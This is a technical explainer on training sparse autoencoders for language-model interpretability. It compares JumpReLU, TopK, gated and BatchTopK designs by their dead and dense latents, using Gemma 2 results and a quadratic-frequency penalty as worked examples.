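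$$\frac{\partial H(z - \theta)}{\partial \theta} := -\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right), \qquad \frac{\partial\, \text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z)}{\partial \theta} := -\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon}\,K\!\left(\frac{z - \theta}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

Here $K$ equals one if its input is between −½ and ½, and zero otherwise. The bandwidth $\varepsilon$ is the width of the window around the threshold, and tokens outside the window contribute nothing. Each token inside it contributes

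$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(2\theta_i\,\mathbf{d}_i \cdot (\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}) - \lambda\Big)$$

Averaging this over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true gradient, known as a kernel density estimate.

For the accurate latent with a threshold of 0.0245, suppose the window contains two tokens, one on each side of the threshold. On the token just below, the latent outputs zero and its contribution is missing, so the first term in the brackets is $2 \times 0.0245^2 \approx 0.0012$. On the token just above, the latent supplies that contribution, so the term is about zero. The average over the two tokens is 0.0006, which equals $\lambda$, so the threshold stays where it is.

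The choice of bandwidth is a tradeoff between noise and bias. Lieberum and colleagues report that if the window is too narrow, the estimates are so noisy that the thresholds fail to train and the SAE never becomes sparse. If it is too wide, the SAE is sparse but reconstructs less well than it could, because the estimate includes tokens far from the threshold. The shape of the window matters little. Rajamanoharan and colleagues got similar results with smoother shapes, including a triangle and a bell curve.

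### How a JumpReLU latent dies

An L1 penalty lowers a latent's pre-activation whenever the latent fires, but this L0 penalty gives the encoder no gradient, so it can stop a latent from firing only by raising the latent's threshold.

A latent for a rare concept can survive this process well. Suppose its pre-activation reaches 0.1 when the concept appears and never exceeds 0.02 otherwise. Firing on irrelevant tokens worsens the reconstruction, so training raises the threshold until it is just above 0.02. The threshold stops there because no pre-activations fall between 0.02 and 0.1 to move it further. The firings at 0.1 are too far above the threshold to affect it, but they still train the encoder and decoder.

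If a latent represents a weak concept and its correct value is always 0.02, each firing reduces the error by 0.0004 but adds 0.0006 to the L0 penalty. The threshold therefore rises above 0.02 and the latent stops firing, no matter how common the concept is.

A silent latent gets no gradient for its encoder or decoder direction. Its threshold can still fall if some pre-activations lie inside the window and firing on those inputs would have reduced the reconstruction error by more than $\lambda$. With a bandwidth of 0.001, the window extends only 0.0005 below the threshold. If every pre-activation is below the window, the threshold gets no gradient either, and the latent is dead. Its pre-activations can then change only through the decoder's bias, which the SAE subtracts from every input before encoding.

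The activation outliers that Simon and colleagues studied can put latents in this position before training starts.

### Gemma Scope's settings

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs in its main release, trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens each. Lieberum and colleagues used the same basic settings for all of them:

| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Scale of the activations | Average squared length of 1 |
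| Initial threshold | 0.001 for every latent |
| Bandwidth | 0.001 |
| Initial encoder | Transpose of the decoder |
| Initial biases | Zero |
| Sparsity coefficient | Rises linearly from 0 to $\lambda$ over the first 10,000 steps |
| Batch size | 4,096 tokens |

Several of these choices help prevent dead latents. The low initial threshold lets nearly every latent with a positive pre-activation fire and learn. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a pre-activation of about 1/64, or 0.016, well above the threshold of 0.001. If the activations are centered, about 47% of latents fire on each token at the start. Those early firings are more likely to be useful because the encoder and decoder directions match, as in TopK SAEs. The gradual increase in $\lambda$ gives latents about 40 million tokens to learn a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. With these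 settings, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had few dead latents without resampling or an auxiliary loss.

Because the thresholds start so low, they also have to rise a long way. Rajamanoharan and colleagues train the logarithm of each threshold, which keeps the threshold positive, and use a learning rate of 0.00007. The Adam optimizer divides each gradient by its typical recent size, so the logarithm can move by only about 0.00007 per step on average. Raising a threshold from 0.001 to 0.0245 therefore takes at least 46,000 steps, or about 190 million tokens, and longer if the gradients are noisy or rare. This may partly explain why L0 falls so slowly at the start of training.

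The numbers in the table apply only to activations at that scale. Raw activations in Gemma 2 vary in length by several orders of magnitude between layers, so without rescaling, each layer would need its own threshold and bandwidth. On its artificial data, *SynthSAEBench* set both to 1.0, a thousand times higher, and also reported few dead latents.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind kept the threshold, bandwidth and encoder initialization but lengthened the increase in $\lambda$ to 50,000 steps. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also uses JumpReLU with an L0 penalty as its main method for Alibaba's Qwen3 models.

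### Aiming for a chosen L0

With a fixed $\lambda$, the final L0 is known only after training. Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested a penalty that aims for a target $T$:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0}{T} - 1\right)^2$$

The SAEs trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B ended up close to their targets, with about the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as before. Gemma Scope 2 uses a similar penalty.

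The effect of an extra firing on the penalty now depends on how many other latents are active on the same token. With $\lambda = 1$, the value used in the test, and a target of 50, an extra firing raises the penalty by 0.0084 if 60 latents are already active and by 0.0004 if 50 are. If only 40 are active, it lowers the penalty by 0.0076. The penalty therefore pushes the SAE to activate more latents on tokens that need few, much as a fixed $k$ does in TopK. The effect still doesn't depend on how strongly or how often the latent fires.

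### Anthropic's 2025 recipe

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for January 2025 describe a different way to train the same activation function:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S \sum_i \tanh\big(4 f_i \|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P \sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - z_i)\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|_2$$

The middle term replaces the count of active latents with a smooth function of their values, so it provides a gradient to the encoder and decoder as well as the thresholds. In Google DeepMind's version, sparsity pressure reaches only the thresholds. The function rises steeply at first and then levels off:

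| Value × decoder length | Penalty as a share of $\lambda_S$ |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 38% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 96% |
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 100% |

Beyond about 0.5, the penalty is nearly constant. It has the same form as the tanh penalty that Anthropic tried on ReLU SAEs in 2024, which produced many dense latents. The 2025 recipe doesn't include firing frequencies, so it is unclear whether the learned thresholds changed that. A few months later, in its April 2025 notes, Anthropic wrote that SAEs and similar models often have a few latents that fire on a large share of tokens.

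The last term, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, is the small penalty on silent latents described earlier. In Anthropic's notes, it contains the latent's output where the formula above has $z_i$. *Sparse but Wrong*, which reimplemented the recipe, uses the pre-activation, and this fits the name better. In this form, the term raises the pre-activation and lowers the threshold whenever a latent is silent. It works at any distance from the threshold and for negative pre-activations, which the usual form of AuxK can't affect.

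The term's weight, $\lambda_P$, is 0.000003. If a normal firing produces a gradient of about 1 on the pre-activation, three firings in a million tokens match the term's total gradient over those tokens, so it has little effect on latents that fire regularly. A dead latent has no other gradient, and because Adam rescales gradients by their recent size, even this tiny one can produce steps of nearly normal size. The term gets the latent firing again, but it doesn't depend on what the reconstruction is missing, so the latent must then learn a useful direction from the reconstruction error.

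Other settings also differ from Gemma Scope's:

- **Bandwidth.** Anthropic uses a bandwidth of 2 and scales activations to an average length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of entries. For vectors with 4,096 entries, this corresponds to about 0.03 at Gemma Scope's scale, a window roughly 30 times as wide. Many more tokens therefore contribute to each threshold's gradient, which should make it less noisy but more biased.
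- **Sparsity schedule.** The weight $\lambda_S$ rises from zero over the entire training run, to a final value of about 20.
- **Encoder scale.** The encoder starts as the decoder's transpose multiplied by $n/M$. Without some such reduction, the initial reconstruction can be far too large. If half of 131,072 random latents fire on a vector with 4,096 entries, and all their directions have length one, their contributions add up to about 16 times the input.

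Anthropic did not test most of these choices separately, so it is hard to say which ones matter.

### An independent test of the recipe

*Sparse but Wrong* tested the recipe on its toy model, in which an average of 11 of the 50 features are present in each input. A wide range of values for $\lambda_S$ produced an L0 close to 11, even though the SAE was not given this number. This suggests that the method can find the right L0 when the data have a clear correct value.

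A likely explanation is that the penalty adds the same amount, $\lambda_S$, for every latent that fires, however strongly it fires. Suppose every real feature has a strength of about 1. Leaving one out adds about 1 to the squared error, while firing a latent for an absent feature doesn't reduce the error at all. Any $\lambda_S$ well between 0 and 1 therefore keeps the real firings and eliminates the false ones, so changing it within that range hardly affects L0. In a language model, feature strengths probably vary continuously, so there may be no such gap between real and false firings.

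The paper then compared JumpReLU with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, training each SAE on a billion tokens. It departed from Anthropic's schedule by raising $\lambda_S$ over only the first 100 million tokens and keeping the learning rate constant.

JumpReLU and BatchTopK did about equally well at sparse probing at low L0, and JumpReLU did better only at high L0. Its decoder directions also overlapped less at high L0. Their overlap was lowest at an L0 of about 250 to 300, while BatchTopK's was lowest at about 200.

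The learned thresholds offer some support for the paper's explanation that JumpReLU benefits from having a separate threshold for each latent. As L0 rose, BatchTopK's shared threshold fell, which it must do to let more latents activate, but JumpReLU's average threshold rose and its thresholds varied more between latents. The paper suggests that the rise may offset encoder biases, which also increased, and that the greater variation may allow each latent to stay near its own best threshold.

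This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it because the two kinds of SAE also differed in sparsity penalty, learning rate and method for reviving dead latents. Training a JumpReLU SAE with the same recipe but only one shared threshold would test it more directly.

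## What side-by-side measurements show

The most detailed published comparison of firing frequencies comes from the paper that introduced JumpReLU SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at a range of sparsity levels on Gemma 2 9B activations after layers 9, 20 and 31. Each SAE had 131,072 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens. The researchers then ran 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens through the model and counted how often each latent fired, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-sequence marker.

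### Dense latents in the three designs

On the residual stream, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs consistently had more dense latents (those active more than 10% of the time) than gated SAEs. Anthropic had earlier found the same difference between TopK and gated SAEs. JumpReLU SAEs had about as many dense latents as TopK SAEs, or fewer. The share of dense latents fell close to zero in the sparsest SAEs, which also reconstructed worst.

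Gated and JumpReLU SAEs had similar numbers of latents that were active more than 1% of the time, but among the SAEs that damaged the language model's predictions least, gated SAEs had considerably more. Frequency histograms for SAEs with an L0 of about 70 help explain this. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs have a small separate hump at very high frequencies, while gated SAEs instead have a shoulder between 1% and 10%.

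The firing frequencies of an SAE's latents add up to L0, so if two SAEs have the same L0, the one with less firing from high-frequency latents has more from lower-frequency ones. Suppose one SAE gets 23 of its 70 active latents per token from 78 latents that each fire on 30% of tokens, and another gets the same 23 from 780 latents that each fire on 3%. The second group contains no dense latents, but it has ten times as many latents that fire on more than 1% of tokens.

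The counts also depend on how the SAEs are matched. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plotted them against the damage to the language model's predictions. A gated SAE needs a higher L0 than a JumpReLU SAE to do equally little damage, so its latents' firing frequencies have a larger sum, and that alone puts more of them above 1%. The higher L0 can't be the whole explanation, because the shoulder also appears at equal L0. But it does strengthen the result above 10%, since gated SAEs had fewer dense latents even though their latents fired more in total.

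Every SAE in the comparison had at most 78 dense latents, or 0.06% of the dictionary. Each dense latent fires on more than 10% of tokens, so 78 of them would contribute at least 7.8 active latents on an average token. All these SAEs had an L0 below 100, so in an SAE with 78 dense latents, those latents would account for about 8% of activations, and probably more.

### Dead latents

JumpReLU SAEs had few dead latents without any special remedy, and TopK SAEs had few with AuxK. The comparison includes no frequency counts for TopK without AuxK. Up to 90% of latents died in the ablation by Gao and colleagues, which suggests that TopK would have had many more dead latents without AuxK.

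Gated SAEs trained with the original loss were the exception. At layer 20, 40% of their latents were dead, or roughly 52,000. At a given L0, the remaining latents must then fire 1.7 times as often on average as they would if none were dead, which would also push some of them past the 1% mark.

The cut-off for a dead latent was one firing in 10 million tokens. The sample had 10.24 million tokens before the team removed special tokens, so a latent counted as dead if it fired at most once. The test easily detects a loss of 40% of the dictionary, but a small difference between two designs could come from latents that fire very rarely, not dead ones.

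### Gemma Scope's width series

Lieberum and colleagues varied only the width of JumpReLU SAEs trained on the residual stream after layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, doubling it at each step from $2^{14}$ (16,384) to $2^{19}$ (524,288) latents. They kept $\lambda$ at 0.0006, and L0 stayed near 50. They counted firings over 20,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, twice as many as in the earlier comparison.

As the width grew, the peak of the histogram and most of its mass moved to lower frequencies. With L0 fixed at 50, the average frequency has to fall, from 0.31% (50/16,384) in the narrowest SAE to 0.0095% (50/524,288) in the widest, or about 1.5 orders of magnitude. But a cluster of very high-frequency latents remained.

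That cluster of dense latents could have disappeared as the SAEs got wider. If every latent in the narrowest SAE split into 32 equally frequent ones, a latent that fires on 40% of tokens would become 32 latents that fire on 1.25% each, and the widest SAE would have no dense latents. Evidently the densest latents don't split this way, and most of the added latents are rarer ones. A shortage of latents is therefore unlikely to be why some stay dense.

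A percentage of dense latents means little without the dictionary width. For example, 78 latents make up 0.48% of the narrowest dictionary in the series and 0.015% of the widest. Lieberum and colleagues published histograms without counts, so it is unclear whether the number of dense latents changes with width. The narrowest SAE was also trained on 4 billion tokens, compared with 8 billion for the others. There is no matching series for gated or TopK SAEs.

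### Human and automated ratings

Rajamanoharan and colleagues also compared how interpretable each design's latents are. They used SAEs trained on the residual stream and on the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. For every combination of design, layer and site, they chose the SAEs with L0 closest to 20, 75 and 150, 81 in total.

Five people each rated one latent from every SAE, in random order and without knowing which design it came from. They answered yes, maybe or no when asked whether each latent mostly represented a single concept. Across the 405 ratings, the three designs received similar proportions of each answer.

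With 135 ratings per design, the study could detect only large differences. If the true rate of yes ratings was around 70% for each design, two designs would have to differ by about 11 percentage points for the gap to be distinguishable from chance. Bussmann and colleagues also object that choosing the SAEs nearest to a target L0 meant directly comparing SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

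The automated study was much larger, covering 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs. Google's Gemini Flash model read sequences that activated a latent, along with the latent's activation values rounded to a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote an explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the values on the same sequences, this time without seeing them. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true values.

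JumpReLU SAEs scored slightly higher on average than gated SAEs, but scores varied far more within each design than between designs. Lieberum and colleagues, who reprint the results, see little discernible difference between the three designs. Latents from a randomly initialized SAE scored much lower, though still above zero on average. The scores pool SAEs with very different L0 values, and they measure how well an explanation fits the examples it was based on, which is easier than predicting new ones.

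Small gaps between automated scores deserve caution. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited the metrics in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs. Most of them varied more between repeated evaluations of the same SAE, and were worse at distinguishing different SAEs, than researchers had assumed.

Neither study provides much evidence about dense latents, because both sampled latents uniformly. If every SAE had the maximum share of dense latents, 0.06%, the 405 human ratings would include 0.24 dense latents on average, so there is at least a 78% chance that nobody rated one. The automated study would include at most about 92 dense latents among its 154,000. Even if all 92 scored zero and every other latent scored 0.5, they would lower the average by only 0.0003.

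Weighting scores by firing frequency would correct for this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that dense JumpReLU latents tended to be less interpretable than others, although their interpretability improved in sparser SAEs.

### Separating the activation function from the rest of the training

The SAEs in the Gemma 2 9B comparison had the same learning rate and batch size, and each encoder started as the transpose of its decoder. But they differed in sparsity penalty and treatment of dead latents as well as activation function. Gated SAEs with the reweighted penalty also had decoder directions of variable length, while the other SAEs kept them at length one.

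The results vary more with the penalty than with the activation function. The contrast between gated and JumpReLU SAEs discussed earlier is one example. TopK and JumpReLU select latents by different rules, but neither penalizes activation strength, and both had more dense latents than gated SAEs. The two versions of the gated SAE share an activation function, but only the one with the original loss had many dead latents.

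None of these comparisons changes only the penalty. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, give an idea of how much other settings can matter. They trained TopK SAEs with $k = 64$ on a middle layer of GPT-2 small, where about 97% of the variance lies along a single direction. They then changed one setting at a time:

| Change | Latents counted as alive | Share not alive |
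|---|---|---|
| None | 2,864 of 3,072 | 7% |
| One latent starts along the dominant direction | 2,106 of 3,072 | 31% |
| Dominant direction removed from the input | 3,072 of 3,072 | 0% |
| Half the width | about 1,530 of 1,536 | under 1% |
| Twice the width | about 4,852 of 6,144 | 21% |
| $k = 32$ | 2,977 of 3,072 | 3% |
| $k = 128$ | 2,639 of 3,072 | 14% |

The figures are medians over ten runs. Delisle and Tan usually count a latent as live if it fires on at least about one in 1,000 tokens. That cut-off is 10,000 times the one used in the Gemma comparison. If they used it here, many of the latents in the last column may just fire rarely.

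Even so, the differences are large within a single activation function. Changing the starting direction of one latent out of 3,072 made the SAE lose more than 700 others. Removing the dominant direction kept every latent above the cut-off, which fits Simon and colleagues' finding that a few high-variance directions can let the same latents be selected on nearly every token.

More latents fell below the cut-off as $k$ rose, whereas fewer latents died at larger $k$ in the study of medical search described earlier. The two studies used different data, widths and definitions of a live latent, so it is unclear which difference explains the opposite trends.

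Delisle and Tan also kept TopK but added an L1 penalty to the loss. L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and reconstruction hardly changed, but the SAE learned different latents. They ranked latents by how much removing each one worsens the language model's predictions. Among the top 50, the share with a close match in another training run rose from 6% to 95%. In a separate set of runs, which also clipped large gradients, the same penalty weight left only 53 latents alive.

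These results show that a penalty can change what an SAE learns even when its activation function and L0 stay nearly the same. Delisle and Tan did not report how the L1 penalty changed firing frequencies. Counting dense latents in such SAEs with and without the penalty would test its effect more cleanly than comparing gated with JumpReLU SAEs.

L0 is difficult to equalize across designs. When Delisle and Tan trained all five on eight models with a target L0 of 64, the ReLU SAEs ended up between 49 and 74 and the gated SAEs between 48 and 70. At equal width, the average latent fires 50% more often at an L0 of 74 than at 49. A ranking of designs at one L0 may also not hold at another, as *Sparse but Wrong* showed for JumpReLU and BatchTopK.

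Some disagreements in the literature probably come from differences like these. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that comparisons of gated and TopK SAEs differ in how they match widths, measure reconstruction quality and treat dead latents, and that their findings on dead latents conflict. For example, Gao and colleagues generally found about as few dead latents in gated SAEs as in TopK SAEs, or fewer, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% on Gemma 2 9B.

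### The five designs together

The table summarizes the Gemma 2 9B results and marks the two designs that the comparison left out.

| Design | Sparsity pressure | Remedy for dead latents | Dead latents | Latents above 10% | Latents above 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gated | L1 on the gate | Resampling with the original loss, none with the reweighted penalty | About 40% at layer 20 with the original loss | Fewest | Similar to JumpReLU, but more when damage to predictions is low |
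| TopK | Fixed number per token | AuxK | Few | More than gated | Similar to JumpReLU or more |
| BatchTopK | Fixed number per batch | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| JumpReLU | L0 | None | Few | More than gated, similar to TopK or fewer | Similar to TopK or fewer |

The closest available results for ReLU SAEs are Anthropic's, but they come from other models, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, so they can't be included in the same ranking.

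No comparison from 2025 or 2026 appears to report firing frequencies for BatchTopK alongside those of the other designs. Oozeer and colleagues counted dense latents in BatchTopK SAEs, but compared them only with their own modifications of BatchTopK. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* includes frequency distributions at $k = 128$, but compares only standard training with a loss that also rewards good reconstructions from fewer latents. The latents trained with the second loss tended to fire less often, another case in which the loss changed the histogram.

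Delisle and Tan trained all five designs but mainly measured how reproducible the latents were. In their main comparison, they set the JumpReLU thresholds by periodic recalibration instead of with an L0 penalty, so we could learn little about the effect of penalizing L0 from the latents' firing frequencies in those SAEs.

The SAEs from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) would be a better source. The team trained more than 200 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M to compare seven designs, including all five in the table. The SAEs have three widths, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and target L0 values from 20 to 640. Every design was trained on the same data in the same order. Each SAE also started with matching encoder and decoder directions, which the team found important for avoiding dead latents.

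Karvonen and colleagues warn that comparing SAEs only on sparsity and reconstruction can hide uninterpretable high-frequency latents. Their evaluation code calculates the percentage of such latents, but the paper reports neither that percentage nor a count of dead latents. Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* page links to the trained SAEs, so other researchers could count both kinds of latent. They would need to interpret the JumpReLU results cautiously, because each SAE was trained on only 500 million tokens, about a quarter of what the original JumpReLU recipe reportedly needs.

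## Why an L0 penalty permits always-on latents, and a penalty that removes them

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs choose their active latents in different ways, yet both end up with more dense latents than gated SAEs. In research notes from 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that both designs control how often latents fire on average, but not how unevenly the firing is divided among them. They also test a modified penalty that removes most dense latents from JumpReLU SAEs.

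### A penalty on the average frequency

Training computes the L0 penalty on a batch of $B$ tokens. Grouping the firings by latent instead of by token gives

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{t=1}^{B}\lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}_t)\|_0 = \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{p}_i = \lambda M\,\bar{p}$$

Here $\hat{p}_i$ is the share of the batch's tokens on which latent $i$ fires, and $\bar{p}$ is the average of these shares over all $M$ latents. The earlier identity between L0 and firing frequencies also applies to the penalty, so at a fixed width the penalty depends only on the mean of the frequency histogram.

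Two imaginary SAEs with 131,072 latents and an L0 of 50 show how much freedom this leaves:

| | Even SAE | Uneven SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Dense latents | None | 78, each firing on 30% of tokens |
| Frequency of every other latent | 0.038% | 0.020% |
| L0 penalty | 50λ | 50λ |
| Sum of squared frequencies | 0.02 | 7.03 |

The L0 penalty is the same for both SAEs, even though dense latents account for nearly half the firing in the uneven one. In the even SAE, one latent's firing rate could rise to 40% without changing L0 if all the others fired 0.8% less often. Smith and colleagues conclude that an L0 penalty puts too little pressure on dense latents to stop them from forming if they help reconstruction.

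They add that a very similar argument applies to TopK. TopK fixes L0 at $k$, so the mean frequency is always $k/M$. A latent that is active on 40% of tokens leaves fewer of the $k$ places for the others, so the mean does not change. BatchTopK fixes the same mean over a whole batch, so the argument should apply to it too.

This explains why nothing prevents dense latents in these designs, but not why gated SAEs have fewer of them. An L1 penalty also doesn't depend on how firing is spread across latents, provided that they fire equally strongly. A latent that fires with a mean value of 10 on 40% of tokens has an average L1 penalty of 4λ, the same as the total for four latents that each fire with that mean value on 10% of tokens. The low count in gated SAEs must have some further cause, such as the larger L1 penalty on strong activations.

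### The quadratic-frequency penalty

Smith and colleagues replace the L0 penalty with one that also grows with the square of each latent's firing frequency:

$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{p}_i\left(1 + \frac{\hat{p}_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

The frequency scale $\omega_0$ is a new setting. For a latent that fires much less often than $\omega_0$, the second term in the brackets is close to zero, so the penalty is nearly the same as L0. At $\omega_0$ the penalty is twice L0, and well above $\omega_0$ it grows roughly with the square of the frequency.

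Suppose $\omega_0 = 0.1$ and some signal is present on 40% of tokens. One latent could represent it, or several could divide it among themselves, each firing on different tokens. The number of active latents per token is the same in each case. Leaving out the common factor λ, the penalties are:

| Division of the firing | L0 penalty | Quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent at 40% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
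| Two latents at 20% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Four latents at 10% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Forty latents at 1% | 0.4 | 0.44 |

The penalty on the single latent is now two and a half times the total for the four. It is about 50λ for the even imaginary SAE and 120λ for the uneven one.

This change is easy to make in JumpReLU training, because the straight-through estimator already provides a gradient for the number of firings, and $\hat{p}_i$ is that number divided by the batch size. In the original JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues expected that changing the loss could reduce dense latents, but found it hard to see how to do the same for TopK.

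### The cost of one more firing

As in the original JumpReLU recipe, the penalty's gradient reaches only the thresholds. A threshold depends on what one additional firing costs, which is the derivative of the penalty with respect to the latent's frequency:

$$\lambda\left(1 + \frac{2\hat{p}_i}{\omega_0}\right)$$

This expression replaces λ in the earlier formula for the threshold's gradient. The table gives its value in multiples of λ for the two scales that Smith and colleagues tested. The last column is for a simpler penalty, proportional to $\hat{p}_i^2$ alone and weighted so that a firing by an average latent is penalized by 1.

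| Firing frequency | L0 | $\omega_0 = 0.1$ | $\omega_0 = 0.01$ | Squared frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 1 | 1.0002 | 1.002 | 0.03 |
| 0.038% (average) | 1 | 1.008 | 1.08 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 26 |
| 10% | 1 | 3 | 21 | 262 |
| 40% | 1 | 9 | 81 | about 1,050 |

With $\omega_0 = 0.1$, the penalty hardly changes for the great majority of latents. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, it triples for a latent that fires on 1% of tokens, a rate well below the usual cut-off for a dense latent.

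The penalty discourages frequent firing without setting a hard limit. In the JumpReLU discussion, the accurate latent's threshold settled at about 0.0245. If that latent fires on 40% of tokens and $\omega_0 = 0.1$, a firing must remove nine times as much error to offset the penalty, which requires a value of about 0.073. Weaker firings push the threshold up. As the latent then fires less often, the penalty per firing falls, so the threshold settles somewhere below 0.073. A latent whose values on those tokens all exceed 0.073 would keep firing on 40% of tokens. With $\omega_0 = 0.01$, its values would need to exceed 0.22 for it to keep firing that often.

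Smith and colleagues considered the squared penalty because it needs no frequency scale, but rejected it because it penalizes very rare latents too little. The average squared frequency splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\hat{p}_i^2 = \bar{p}^2 + \text{Var}(\hat{p})$$

If the mean frequency is fixed, reducing this penalty means reducing the variance, which pulls latents toward the mean from both sides. The penalty per firing for a latent with a frequency of 0.001% would be about a fortieth of that for an average latent, so the thresholds of rare latents would fall and they would start to fire on less relevant tokens. The histogram would lose its rare latents as well as its dense ones, making it a poor match for language, where many concepts are rare. The linear term in the quadratic-frequency penalty prevents this by penalizing every firing by at least λ.

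### The test on Gemma 2 9B

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,072 latents from scratch on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using instruction-tuning data. They compared the two quadratic-frequency variants with standard JumpReLU, gated and TopK SAEs at a range of sparsity levels.

The new penalty made reconstruction slightly worse than in standard JumpReLU SAEs at the same L0, probably because training no longer minimizes L0 directly. The modified SAEs still compared favourably with TopK and gated SAEs.

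The penalty largely eliminated latents with firing frequencies above 10%. The rest of the frequency histogram kept its shape, particularly with $\omega_0 = 0.1$, as expected given the small change in how ordinary latents are penalized. Many firings of dense latents may contribute little, since a moderate increase in their penalty was enough to remove these latents.

Many firings can move to rarer latents without noticeably changing the histogram's shape. If L0 stays the same, the rarer latents must make up all the firings that the dense latents lose. In the imaginary uneven SAE, removing the 78 dense latents at a constant L0 would add 23 firings per token to the other latents, nearly doubling their average frequency. On the histogram's logarithmic axis, doubling is a shift of only 0.3 steps, which is easy to miss. The histograms therefore show that the dense latents are gone, but give little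 information about what replaced them.

### Weighting interpretability scores by frequency

Measuring the benefit was harder, because removing a few dozen latents from a dictionary of 131,072 can barely change the average interpretability score. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each latent's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency:

$$\bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

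The denominator is the mean L0. The weighted average is the expected score of a randomly chosen firing, which is close to what a researcher sees when looking at the latents active on some text. The unweighted average is the expected score of a latent chosen at random from the dictionary, regardless of how often it fires.

Their extreme case of an SAE made up mostly of word-pair detectors shows how far the two averages can differ. Suppose 4,096 of its 131,072 latents do the reconstruction, and each of these has a score of 0 and fires on half of all tokens. Each of the rest detects a word pair, has a perfect score of 1 and fires on one token in 100,000. The unweighted average is 0.97, but the weighted average is 0.0006 because the word-pair latents contribute only 1.3 of the roughly 2,050 firings on an average token.

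The difference can also be large in a more realistic SAE. Suppose that L0 is 70 and that 78 dense latents each fire on 30% of tokens. If the dense latents score 0.1 and all the others score 0.6, the unweighted average is 0.5997 and the weighted average is 0.43.

The team scored the latents by having a language model explain each one and then estimate its activity. The examples behind each explanation included the latent's strongest activations, samples from each part of its activation range, and random text on which it did not activate. The score is the rank correlation between the estimated and true peak activations.

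The unweighted averages showed no clear pattern. Gated and TopK SAEs did slightly better at some sparsity levels, and the JumpReLU variants slightly worse. The weighted averages were more informative:

- Nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as L0 increased.
- The quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs.
- At low L0, gated SAEs had the best scores of all.
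- At high L0, the scores of the quadratic-frequency SAEs began to rise again.

Smith and colleagues have no good explanation for the last result and did not investigate it further. Part of the reason may be that the penalty prevents dense latents from supplying the extra firings at high L0. That could stop the scores from falling, but it doesn't explain why they rose. They may have risen because latents mix fewer concepts as L0 approaches the right value, as *Sparse but Wrong* found. An increase in dense latents could hide this benefit in the other designs. Nobody seems to have tested whether these two effects together explain the result.

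The team also broke the scores down by firing frequency for standard JumpReLU and for the variant with $\omega_0 = 0.01$. Frequent latents tended to score lower in both, at every sparsity level. But the variant still had some frequent latents that were interpretable, so a high frequency doesn't by itself make a latent uninterpretable.

### Does the penalty only divide dense latents?

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may break each dense latent into several rarer ones that are just as hard to interpret. Such a split lowers the loss in the worked example. Dividing a 40% latent into four cuts its penalty from 2.0 to 0.8 without changing what the SAE reconstructs or how many latents are active. Dividing it into five latents at 8% would also reduce the count of dense latents from one to zero.

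The weighted scores partly test whether the quadratic-frequency penalty just splits dense latents into equally obscure parts. Such a split would leave the weighted average unchanged. For example, a dense latent that fires on 40% of tokens and scores 0.2 adds $0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.08$ to the numerator of the average, and four latents that each fire on 10% of tokens with the same score add $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.08$. Quadratic-frequency SAEs tended to score higher than standard JumpReLU SAEs, so their extra firings probably went to latents that were at least somewhat easier to describe.

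A better score still doesn't guarantee a better account of the language model. Suppose a dense signal is split across several latents, one of which carries it only on punctuation. The explanation "fires on punctuation" would predict that latent's activity well but reveal nothing about the signal.

The signal could also spread into latents that represent something else. When a dense latent's threshold rises, the part of the signal it no longer supplies becomes reconstruction error. Training can reduce that error by tilting the decoder directions of other latents that are active on the same tokens, much as it mixes features when L0 is too low. A more direct test, which Smith and colleagues don't report, would check whether the new latents point in the same directions as the old dense ones and fire on the same tokens. They note that gated SAEs might be dividing dense latents too, which would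 fit the shoulder between 1% and 10% in the gated histograms.

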